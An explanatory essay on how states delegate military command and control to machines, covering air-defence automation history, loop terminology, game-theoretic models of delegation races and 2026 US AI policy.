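# Delegating military command and control to machines: air defence, nuclear early warning and AI in war

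## What does it mean to hand command and control to a machine?

Command and control is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment used to exercise it. Since the 1950s states have let machines take or shape some command decisions. They began with air defence and systems that warn of nuclear attack, and in the 2020s they have used artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets and plan operations. Delegation means giving a machine or a subordinate the power to take a decision that a commander would otherwise take. A machine "takes" a decision when its output determines what happens next without a person choosing in between.

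NATO's definition of command and control, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing forces and carrying out orders. The American definition, which the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan adopts in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), adds that commanders work through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. A radar or a computer can therefore be part of command and control without holding any authority.

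Commanders also routinely delegate authority to people. Under what Western armed forces call mission command, a commander states the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces this practice to the German army. A machine given authority, by contrast, works from software and settings that other people fixed earlier, sometimes years earlier.

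The rest of these definitions use the same example. A warship is patrolling near a foreign coast in peacetime, during a period of tension. Its radar picks up an approaching aircraft that the crew cannot identify.

### One engagement, step by step

The ship first has to detect the aircraft. A single radar return means little, so the ship's combat system links repeated returns into a "track", a computer record of one object's position, altitude, speed and heading. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes US Navy forces that monitor the air out to more than 300 nautical miles and may have over 100 aircraft on their screens at once. The officer on watch sees each aircraft as a symbol drawn by software.

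Next the crew classifies the aircraft (airliner, fighter, helicopter, missile) and identifies it as friendly, neutral or hostile. In practice the two steps run together. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), report studies of US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. Six cues carried the most weight, in this order:

1. where the aircraft came from
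2. its response to Identification Friend or Foe, a radio system that asks an aircraft's transponder for a code
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. distance from a commercial air lane
6. the signature of its radar emissions

The crews began with a guess, such as "airliner", and compared the cues with what an airliner ought to do. Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that the crews dropped the guess when a cue did not fit. The crews changed the threat rating, and in about 36% of such cases they also offered an explanation for the odd cue. Software can make the same comparisons and label the track.

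Next, a person or a machine decides how to respond. The officer can send a fighter to look, radio a warning, raise the ship's readiness, fire, or wait. A machine can recommend one of these responses or carry one out unprompted. Firing involves matching a weapon to the target, timing the launch and guiding the missile, and a computer can also perform each of these tasks. The last step is to assess whether the missile hit, whether the aircraft is still coming, and whether the ship should fire again.

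A widely used scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divides the tasks a machine can do into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each can be automated to a different extent. Detection on the ship is acquisition, classification and identification are analysis, and assessment starts the cycle again with fresh information. The ship's air defence therefore has no single level of automation. It may track aircraft with no human help and still need a person to turn a firing key. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes the work left to people as well as removing some of it. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory says that in air defence it turns operators into supervisors of automated processes.

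### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is this cycle from observing to acting and back. Three phrases describe a person's role in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the categories in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in weapons.

| Phrase | American category | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No missile leaves until the officer has selected the aircraft as a target |
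| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The system fires at the aircraft by itself unless the officer stops it |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | The system selects the aircraft and fires, and no one is in a position to step in |

The Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, because they can select and engage targets without further input once a crew switches them on.

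A human in the loop may control less than the phrase suggests. Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the missile to its target. The operator must still select the target, which can be a specific group but not a whole type. If three more aircraft joined the unidentified one, the officer could release missiles against that flight of four and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. It would no longer be semi-autonomous if the officer told it to shoot at any fighter of a certain model.

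A crew's settings matter as much as the weapon's design. Patriot, an American land-based air-defence system, has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator intervenes and a semi-automatic mode in which it fires only when told to. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a newer case, the Altius drone. The arms company Anduril marketed the drone as having an "operator on the loop", but its users allowed it less autonomy than it was capable of, and Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

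American policy requires that every such weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that this does not require manual control, because a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon. A commentary in War on the Rocks rejects phrases such as "human in the loop" altogether because they imply continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. An ordinary homing missile, for example, needs no further human input once fired. The phrases survive because they are short and widely used. The American definitions may change, since in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

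### Firing, proposing and shaping

Phrases such as "human in the loop" were made for weapons, but much of what commanders delegate to machines does not involve firing weapons. It helps to distinguish between machines that fire, machines that propose actions for a person to approve, and machines that shape what commanders see and plan.

Suppose the ship's crew has set its defences to fire at anything that meets certain conditions of speed, height and heading. The unidentified aircraft meets them, and the system fires a missile. People made their decisions earlier, when they wrote the conditions, sent the ship to this coast and switched the system on. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that any account of human control should include these stages of design and planning. A captain who turns on automatic fire for ten minutes over an empty sea keeps far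 more control than one who leaves it on all week beside a busy air route, although the same loop phrase describes both.

Now suppose the machine only makes recommendations. It marks the aircraft as hostile, moves it to the top of a list and recommends a missile, which the officer then fires or doesn't. This is a decision-support system, software that sorts information, ranks targets or proposes plans for people who keep formal authority. Trabucco and Larsen find such systems both in the command posts of fighting units and in the headquarters that plan whole campaigns.

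Engineers' choices about a display can affect whether an officer fires a missile. This influence is harder to notice than a machine's recommendation because nobody asks the display for a verdict. The naval displays that Dennehy and colleagues set out to replace showed aircraft from above, as flat symbols. The officer had to select an aircraft's track and read a line of text to learn its altitude, then keep reading and compare the values to learn whether it was climbing or descending. Dennehy and colleagues warn that a person who cannot see the altitude may assume one that fits the situation. Their own prototype ranked every track by threat to direct the officer's attention, so the officer would look at a low-ranked aircraft late or not at all.

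The same influence extends to planning, which determines where the ship patrols, what traffic its crew expects and which responses the captain has rehearsed. Shanahan expects that, in the near term, AI will bring better and faster results in planning than in running operations. He also describes a future in which commanders choose from options that software has generated. They would judge those options but probably not consider any that the software left out. American weapons policy barely covers this kind of delegation. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall.

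### Formal and effective delegation

Delegation is formal when an order, a regulation or a setting gives the machine the decision. It is effective when a person formally decides but in practice accepts the machine's recommendation. For example, an officer might have ten seconds to respond to a recommendation on a screen, with a label that reads "hostile" as the only information available. If the officer approves it, the log will record a human decision, even though the software that produced the label largely determined the outcome.

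Trabucco's essay illustrates how a small change in presentation can influence an operator. If one system reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy and another stresses the 5% probability that it is not, the operator may well respond differently to each, even though the data are identical. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that an officer has in effect delegated decisions to the machine. An officer who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100 may have checked every case and found it right. Whether the officer has delegated the decisions depends on whether he or she would refuse when the machine is wrong, given the time and other sources of information available. People can seldom tell this from records of approvals, which is one reason they can argue about the same system for years.

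### Tactical and strategic decisions

NATO places the battles and engagements of individual units at the tactical level. At the operational level above it, headquarters plan campaigns that serve strategic objectives. Whether to fire at one aircraft is a tactical decision, but whether to start a war with the country that owns it, or widen an existing war, is a strategic decision that governments normally reserve for themselves.

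In peacetime, a missile fired from a ship at a foreign military aircraft might start a war. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and a tactical act can cause it even if nobody has made a strategic decision. A navy that lets a machine decide whether to fire at individual aircraft may therefore, in some circumstances, also delegate part of the decision to go to war without meaning to.

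A machine that assesses unidentified aircraft is also easier to test beforehand than one that decides whether to start a war. Crews make these assessments repeatedly, at sea and in exercises, so a navy can compare the machine's answers with theirs. Governments rarely decide to start wars, and no one can rerun the decision to see how the alternative would have gone.

### Written rules and learned software

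Liebhaber and Feher made such a comparison, using a program of written rules based on what they had learned from the crews. For the approaching aircraft, the program would start from a template, say "airliner", which holds a range of expected values for each cue and a baseline threat rating. It then checks the six main cues. A value outside the expected range lowers the template's fit by that cue's weight. The values also raise or lower the threat rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. If all six cues match, the program stops. Otherwise it checks further cues until the fit is back at 100% or no cues remain. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced crew members at 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion. This was within the range of variation among the experts themselves.

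An engineer who wants to know why the aircraft scored so high can find the line in the program that added 1.8. The rule may still be bad, because its numbers came from the judgments of experienced crews and would include any mistake those crews shared.

Trabucco and Larsen distinguish an algorithm, a list of precise steps that a person may write, from machine learning, in which a program improves with experience or data. To build a classifier for the ship by machine learning, engineers would gather thousands of recorded tracks along with the true identity of each aircraft. A training procedure would then adjust the program's internal numbers, possibly millions of them, until its answers matched the records, without anyone writing a rule about 500 knots. The program may find patterns that no officer could put into words, but it may also pick up coincidences in the recordings. If every airliner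 in the data flew by day, the program may classify an airliner flying at night as suspicious.

Inspecting the numbers inside learned software seldom explains why it gave a particular answer, so Trabucco and Larsen, like many others, call it a "black box". Written rules tend to fail in situations their writers did not foresee, whereas learned software tends to fail when a situation is unlike its training data, and its makers may not know beforehand which situations those are. Further training can also change how the software behaves, so American policy requires new testing when machine learning alters a weapon's operating state, according to the Congressional Research Service.

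A large language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can answer questions, plan, and act through software tools. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. With tools, it can work as an AI agent, which Shanahan defines as autonomous software that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts towards goals without constant human intervention. Unlike a rule-based program, which considers only the cues its programmers listed, a language model takes in whatever text it is given, and the wording of a report can change its answer.

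On the ship, such a model would be a poor substitute for the radar software, but it could summarise the day's intelligence on flights from a nearby airfield, draft the radio warning, or lay out courses of action for the captain. At headquarters, it could write the patrol plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most capable available) inside an autonomous weapon. As far as is publicly known, the American military uses these models to propose actions and shape commanders' understanding of the situation, and uses other software to fire weapons.

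## Why would a state at war hand decisions to a machine?

Four pressures push a state at war to delegate decisions to machines: too little time to decide, too many targets for the people on duty, lost or jammed communications, and fear that the rival will delegate first. They often occur together, but each has its own remedies. A state that mistakes one for another, for example by treating them all as a need for speed, may delegate a decision it could have left to people.

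### Too little time

In a war, the warship from the previous section might face an enemy missile skimming the waves towards it. The ship's radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon, roughly 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres away, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 m up can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km. The missile covers that distance in some 90 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds at 900 m/s.

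The officer can use only part of this time. Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to form a reliable track, the captain wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away, and the ship's interceptor takes 8 seconds to fly that far. The officer then has about 59 seconds to decide about the slower missile, enough to check the transponder reply and ask a colleague, but less than 8 seconds for the faster one, enough only to accept or refuse a label on a screen. Patriot crews faced a similar shortage of time against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, uses the Phalanx, a last-ditch defensive gun on American warships, as an example of how combat can demand faster reactions than people can manage.

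A navy can regain some of this time by putting radar on an aircraft. At 3,000 m, the radar would detect the same missile from about 235 km away, a distance the missile would take 13 minutes to cover at 300 m/s. Automation can also save time without taking over the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that software which recognised a nuclear launch sooner would give leaders more time to think about it.

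### Too many targets

Many missiles arriving together can overwhelm a crew that would have enough time for any one of them. If each decision takes 10 seconds, an officer with 59 seconds can deal with five missiles but not a sixth. More officers would help, until they spend their time working out which missiles the others are handling.

The same thing happens in intelligence work, even when no single item is urgent. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, notes in a 2026 report that a modern headquarters receives more data than its staff can sort. In 2017, when analysts had more drone video than they could watch, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses machine learning to find objects in the footage. A state in this position can train more analysts, collect less, or let software choose what the analysts see. The last option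 is the cheapest, and it delegates part of the decision to software even if a person approves every strike.

### Lost or jammed communications

When a drone loses its radio link, its operator can no longer approve what it does. Its makers have to decide beforehand whether it will then fly home, circle until the link returns, carry on to a target that a person has already chosen, or look for a new target by itself. Only the last option gives the machine the choice of target. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that nobody can then call the weapon back if it goes wrong.

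The enemy controls much more of this pressure than of the others. A state that jams its opponent's drones gives that opponent a reason to build drones that need no link. Better radios, or a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it, weaken that reason. A state can also give authority in advance to a person on board, such as a ship's captain, instead of to a machine, but a small drone has no room for a person.

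### Fear that the rival will delegate first

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines "are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses his question to illustrate a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. When one side automates to react faster, the other does the same to keep up, and both may end up with less control over the war and no advantage.

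This fear is about what the rival might do, so a state can feel it even when its crews have time to spare, few targets and working radios. Aircraft-mounted radars and extra analysts do little to reduce it.

### A model with two states

In this example, each of two states either keeps human approval or delegates decisions to machines. If both keep approval, both score 0. If only one delegates, it gains *a* from being faster and the other loses *b*. Any state that delegates also loses *c* through accidents, such as firing at the wrong aircraft. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each loses a further *e* from the extra harm caused by two automated forces reacting to each other. The table shows one state's score, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements. Swapping the two states' choices gives the other's score.

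| Case | Neither delegates | This state alone delegates | Rival alone delegates | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap accidents: *a* = *b* = 3, *c* = *e* = 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| Fear of falling behind: *a* = 1, *b* = 4, *c* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Costly accidents: *a* = *b* = 3, *c* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

When accidents do little harm, a state does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 instead of −3 if the rival delegates too. Both states therefore delegate and get −2 each, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same structure to describe the case for racing to build human-level AI, a case they then reject.

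In the fear-of-falling-behind case, a state that delegates alone scores −1, compared with 0 if both hold back, so neither wants to go first. But if its rival delegates, a state scores −3 by following and −4 by holding back. If *p* is the chance that the rival delegates, keeping human approval scores −4*p* on average and delegating scores −1 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so restraint holds only if each state thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back.

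When accidents are costly, neither state delegates. Even if one did, the other would still hold back, because holding back would give it −3 and delegating would give it −5. In general, a state will delegate against a restrained rival if *a* is greater than *c*, and against a delegating rival if *b* is greater than *c* + *e*.

War raises *a* and *b*. An officer who reacts too slowly to a foreign aircraft may be embarrassed in peacetime but lose the ship in war. If *b* rises from 4 to 6 in the fear-of-falling-behind case, the tipping point falls from one half to one quarter, so a state may delegate even when its rival will probably show restraint. If *a* also rises from 1 to 3, each state delegates whether or not it trusts the other, and both end at −3.

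The effect of war on *c* is harder to predict. Shooting down the wrong aircraft in peacetime is dangerous partly because it may start a war, and a state already fighting the aircraft's owner has less reason to fear that. But wartime brings more confusing air traffic and more jamming, so the machine will probably make more mistakes.

### Getting the cost of accidents wrong

Now suppose that *c* is really 4 but both governments believe it is 1, so they underestimate the harm from accidents. Both therefore delegate, expecting −2, but get −5. Even a government certain that its rival would delegate should have kept human approval, which would have scored −3.

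One government's mistake can sometimes lead both states to delegate. In the fear-of-falling-behind case, if one state believes that *c* is 0.5 when it is 2, it delegates whatever its rival does. The rival knows the true value of *c* and can see that the machine is dangerous, but its best choice is still to delegate.

A government might get *c* wrong during what Horowitz calls "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does and look less carefully for errors. Later the mistake can reverse, and people distrust systems that have become reliable. Rare failures are also hard to detect in trials. If a system misidentifies an aircraft once in 1,000 engagements, 100 trials will show no fault about 90% of the time.

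Haste makes this worse, because a military finds out what *c* is by testing. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A military would need to do the same kind of testing before delegating decisions to a machine. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that wars between smaller powers could have a similar effect on AI, because time pressure and scarcity favour quick deployment over safety. They consider this one of the more speculative parts of their argument, and note that armies also like predictable weapons.

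### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, a later edition) opens with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fire in self-defence because he suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of being about to shoot.

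Schelling found that when calm players know the odds, successive rounds of "he thinks I think" do not keep adding to the danger. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 20% on each side, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If it is 80%, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack at once. The switch comes at 50%, and below that the players' fears of each other's fears add nothing to the original risk.

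The spiral returns if the players are nervous, because each one's nervousness feeds the other's. It can also return even between calm governments if their warning systems are imperfect. A warning system may mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack tends to demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other side has more to fear and adjusts its own system in turn. Depending on the numbers, the process may settle or keep escalating. Even if it settles, the risk of accidental war is higher than the two sides would have chosen together.

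Switching an air-defence system to automatic mode is a similar adjustment. The state accepts more mistaken shots in return for fewer late ones, and if the rival notices, it has a reason to do the same. Schelling also thought the two sides could escape this pressure by making their retaliatory forces safe from a first strike. Leaders who know they can still retaliate tomorrow have less need to react within minutes to what may be a false alarm.

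### Horowitz on machine speed

Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) extended the argument to autonomous weapons. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrated on how these weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control over the battle. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarises his conclusions. Speed could reward whoever strikes first in a crisis, but a government unsure of its own weapons, and of how the enemy's weapons are programmed to respond, might hesitate to start a conflict. An arms race could follow if fear of what others are building outweighs officers' unease about unproven systems, though Horowitz did not expect one in the short term. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that he added at a seminar that a country fighting at machine speed can also lose faster.

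Horowitz describes the fear that a government might lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces. In response, it might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands, or predelegation, which means giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the governments most willing to accept risky automation, including automated retaliation as a threat, will be those that doubt their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. In the model, *b* is largest for a state that thinks it may not survive the first strike. This agrees with Schelling's remedy. It also means that a stronger power can push a weaker one towards delegation by getting better at finding the weaker state's missiles,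 even if it automates nothing itself.

### Why a rival cannot check

Suppose two states in the fear-of-falling-behind case sincerely want to keep human approval. Each has to be more than half sure that the other will keep it too, so each needs a way to find out.

Satellites that can count ships and missile silos cannot tell whether a Patriot battery is in automatic or semi-automatic mode, because the launchers look the same and the crew can change the setting. An inspector who read the software would learn only about that day's version, which the owner could later replace. The inspector would also learn the system's weaknesses, which gives the owner a good reason to refuse the visit. Exercises are a limited guide because a state may behave differently in war. An officer's presence at the console is weak evidence that a person is making the decisions, since the officer may approve whatever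 the machine proposes.

Schelling described this difficulty before it involved software. Two governments might agree to make their alert systems less sensitive, but neither could observe whether the other had complied, because sensitivity depends partly on how long leaders will wait to be sure and what risks they will take in an emergency. If a violation had any consequence, it would be war, and by then it would be too late to complain.

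AI makes states less certain of each other's capabilities as well as their intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states might therefore each believe that they would win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite formal work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety, and other work in which a state learns that it is far behind and gives up, which lowers the risk. Uncertainty does not always intensify a race, but a military that plans for the worst will tend to assume that the other side has already delegated.

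Better inspection would help in only one of the model's three cases. When accidents do great harm, neither state needs it. When they do little harm, a state certain that its rival was holding back would still delegate and collect its 2 points, so the two states would need a penalty for delegating as well as inspection. Scharre compares stock markets, where trading programs have caused sudden crashes and regulators responded by halting trade automatically when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, but they can bargain over things they can see, as Schelling suggested. For instance, two navies could agree to keep their ships out of missile range of each other, and satellites could check that they did.

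### Is speed worth that much?

Much of the argument depends on *a* and *b* being large, and critics doubt that they usually are. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, calls speed "a necessary but not sufficient condition for advantage". She imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. This mismatch delays the strike, duplicates surveillance and wastes fuel, because the fast team sped up only its own part of a joint operation.

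Often the delay comes from communication or travel rather than the decision. Horowitz makes this point about mobile missile launchers, which some analysts fear that AI will expose. An attacker who finds a launcher must still pass on its position and get a weapon there before it drives away. Saving 20 seconds on a decision matters a great deal to a ship with a missile 30 seconds away, but hardly at all to a bomber crew with two hours to fly. Scharre accepts that speed already requires automation in the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles, but would regard its spread to wider areas of war as a significant change.

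Cold War history gives the sceptics some support. In one of the studies Grauer reviewed, Caitlin Talmadge found that new technologies rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves. More often, they accelerated pressures that came from political and military choices. A model that starts with two governments already worried about speed leaves out those choices.

Commanders also dislike losing control. Horowitz argues that leaders try not to limit their own options in a conflict, and that militaries want above all systems that work. He quotes General Robin Rand, who in 2016 ran the American command responsible for nuclear bombers, on why the new B-21 should have a crew: "I like the man in the loop". In the model, this is a further disadvantage of delegating, and it moves states towards the bottom row of the table.

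But this reluctance is strongest for nuclear weapons, and armed forces tolerate many accidental deaths elsewhere. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. An organisation that treats such losses as normal may also accept a machine that occasionally kills the wrong people, provided that it seems to win. The reluctance is therefore a good reason to doubt that states will soon automate nuclear launch, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will gradually automate air defence, targeting or drones.

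### "Wartime speed"

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to adopt AI quickly. In a new AI strategy, he told senior commanders and officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026), where alignment means how far an AI system does what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of his seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

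Three days later Hegseth gave a speech on the same theme. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own report by Lopez, quotes him as saying that "speed wins; speed dominates". It also says he named test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as operational risks. ARI attributes the phrase "wartime speed" to Hegseth, but it appears in neither the strategy nor Lopez's report. Hegseth's own words were "wartime footing" and "wartime approach", which mean much the same. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for defence contractors, uses "wartime speed" to describe the whole programme.

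In the model's terms, Hegseth asserts that *b* is larger than *c*, but he estimates neither, and a department that treats testing as an obstacle will find it harder to learn what *c* is. Still, a department can adopt AI without delegating decisions to it. Much of the strategy concerns data, hiring and office software for three million staff, and its public text contains no order for any weapon to fire without approval.

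Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that rivals' plans for "intelligentized warfare" press US forces to adopt AI faster, and that this pressure can make an institution less patient with evaluation and debate.

Analysts disagree about whether this amounts to an arms race. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, predicted that autonomous weapons were bound to set one off. Scharre answered that there was no arms race by the usual definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast on both sides. One estimate, now old, put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) saw the danger in the belief that a race is on, which could lead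 every country to deploy unsafe systems in a hurry. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expects states' beliefs about AI to matter as much as its capabilities.

The fear-of-falling-behind case shows how such a belief can come true. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will delegate, so it keeps human approval. Then the rival's defence minister announces that speed wins. The government raises its estimate to 60% and now does best to delegate, although the rival's weapons have not changed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related objection to racing for human-level AI. They argue that racing might be justified if the other side were certain to race, but that one side's conduct affects whether the other will. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They were writing about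 building the most powerful AI, not letting it command weapons, but a Chinese planner reading Hegseth's order has to guess at American intentions on both.

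## Which decisions have air-defence systems been allowed to make?

The United States began automating air defence in the 1950s, because people who plotted radar reports by hand and passed them on by telephone could not keep up with jet bombers. The Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of more than 20 direction centres that began operating in 1958. Radars sent their returns over telephone lines to each centre, where a computer combined them into tracks and calculated where a fighter would have to fly to intercept each bomber.

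The computer tracked aircraft, and operators decided which were hostile and which fighter or missile to send. They had time to decide because a bomber flying at 900 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 300 km. The computer then guided the fighter or missile. It sent steering commands straight to the autopilot in some fighters, and it steered Bomarc, a long-range missile, until the missile's own radar found the target.

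A warhead from an intercontinental missile, at about 7 km per second, covers the same distance in 43 seconds. Safeguard, the first operational American defence against such missiles, left far less to people. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls it "near-autonomous", meaning that people gave permission to start and the computer then fought most of the battle. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, thinks this was a reasonable choice. Safeguard's job was to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space". There are no airliners at that height, and in a nuclear war a commander will accept many mistaken shots to avoid missing a warhead. The United States operated Safeguard only briefly in the 1970s, but its software logic remained in use afterwards.

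### Four systems still in service

The table describes four later systems. It draws mainly on Hawley and on a survey of public documents by Watts and Bode (2021), *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*.

| System | What the machine can do | What people decide or can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (1980), a ship's last-ditch gun | Detect, track and rank threats, fire, check for a kill, move to the next threat | They switch on automatic mode and can override it |
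| Aegis (1983), a warship's radar, computers and missiles | Track more than 100 objects and, in automatic mode, fire at cruise missiles | They choose the mode, set the conditions for automatic fire and can block launches |
| Patriot (1984), land-based missiles | Classify tracks, choose a launcher and, in automatic mode, fire | In semi-automatic mode they must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode they can halt one. In either mode they can abort a missile in flight |
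| Iron Dome (2011), Israeli defence against rockets and shells | Predict where a rocket will land, advise whether to intercept and, in automatic mode, fire | In manual mode they must authorise the interception, often within seconds |

The US Navy wanted a gun like Phalanx after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967. Until then, naval air defences had been meant mainly to stop aircraft. In automatic mode, Phalanx's search radar detects a missile about 10 miles away, and the software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. A second radar locks on at 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles and keeps firing until the missile is no longer a threat. A missile flying at 900 m/s covers the 8 miles between detection and the first shot in about 15 seconds, and in that time the crew can decide only whether to stop the gun.

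The crew does more against slower targets. A version introduced in 1999 added consoles that let operators see and identify helicopters and small boats before firing.

Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes for salvos too large for a crew to handle, as Paul Scharre explained in his letter *Appropriate autonomy* (Armed Forces Journal, 2010). On an Aegis ship, officers can write the conditions for automatic fire hours or days in advance. The Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

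Iron Dome's software also helps to decide which rockets to ignore. It predicts where each one will land and saves interceptors for those that threaten people or buildings. If a prediction is wrong, a rocket may hit a house even though no officer chose to leave it undefended.

Accounts differ on how much Iron Dome's crews decide. The Pentagon said in 2020 that a person is always in the loop, while some analysts say the system selects and attacks targets fully autonomously. In March 2018, Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. Zvika Haimovich, the general in charge of Israel's air defences, blamed "over-sensitivity" in the system and denied that anyone had made an error. "We had five seconds to decide," he said. In that time, an operator who must approve a launch can check little more than one who can only stop it.

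### How Patriot's automatic mode became normal

The US Army developed Patriot to replace older anti-aircraft missiles. Its semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on one of them, Hawk, with more help from the computer. Its automatic mode was so different that Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard.

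Patriot works much lower in the sky than Safeguard did, among airliners and friendly fighters, so it has far more chances to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. In automatic mode, operators could stop an engagement but had few ways to influence how the software chose its targets.

Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the opposite view, at least for use against aircraft, and when the first units received the system in January 1984, their guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode anyway, because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In a letter, *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley recalls that the official position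 against automatic mode lasted until the Gulf War of 1991.

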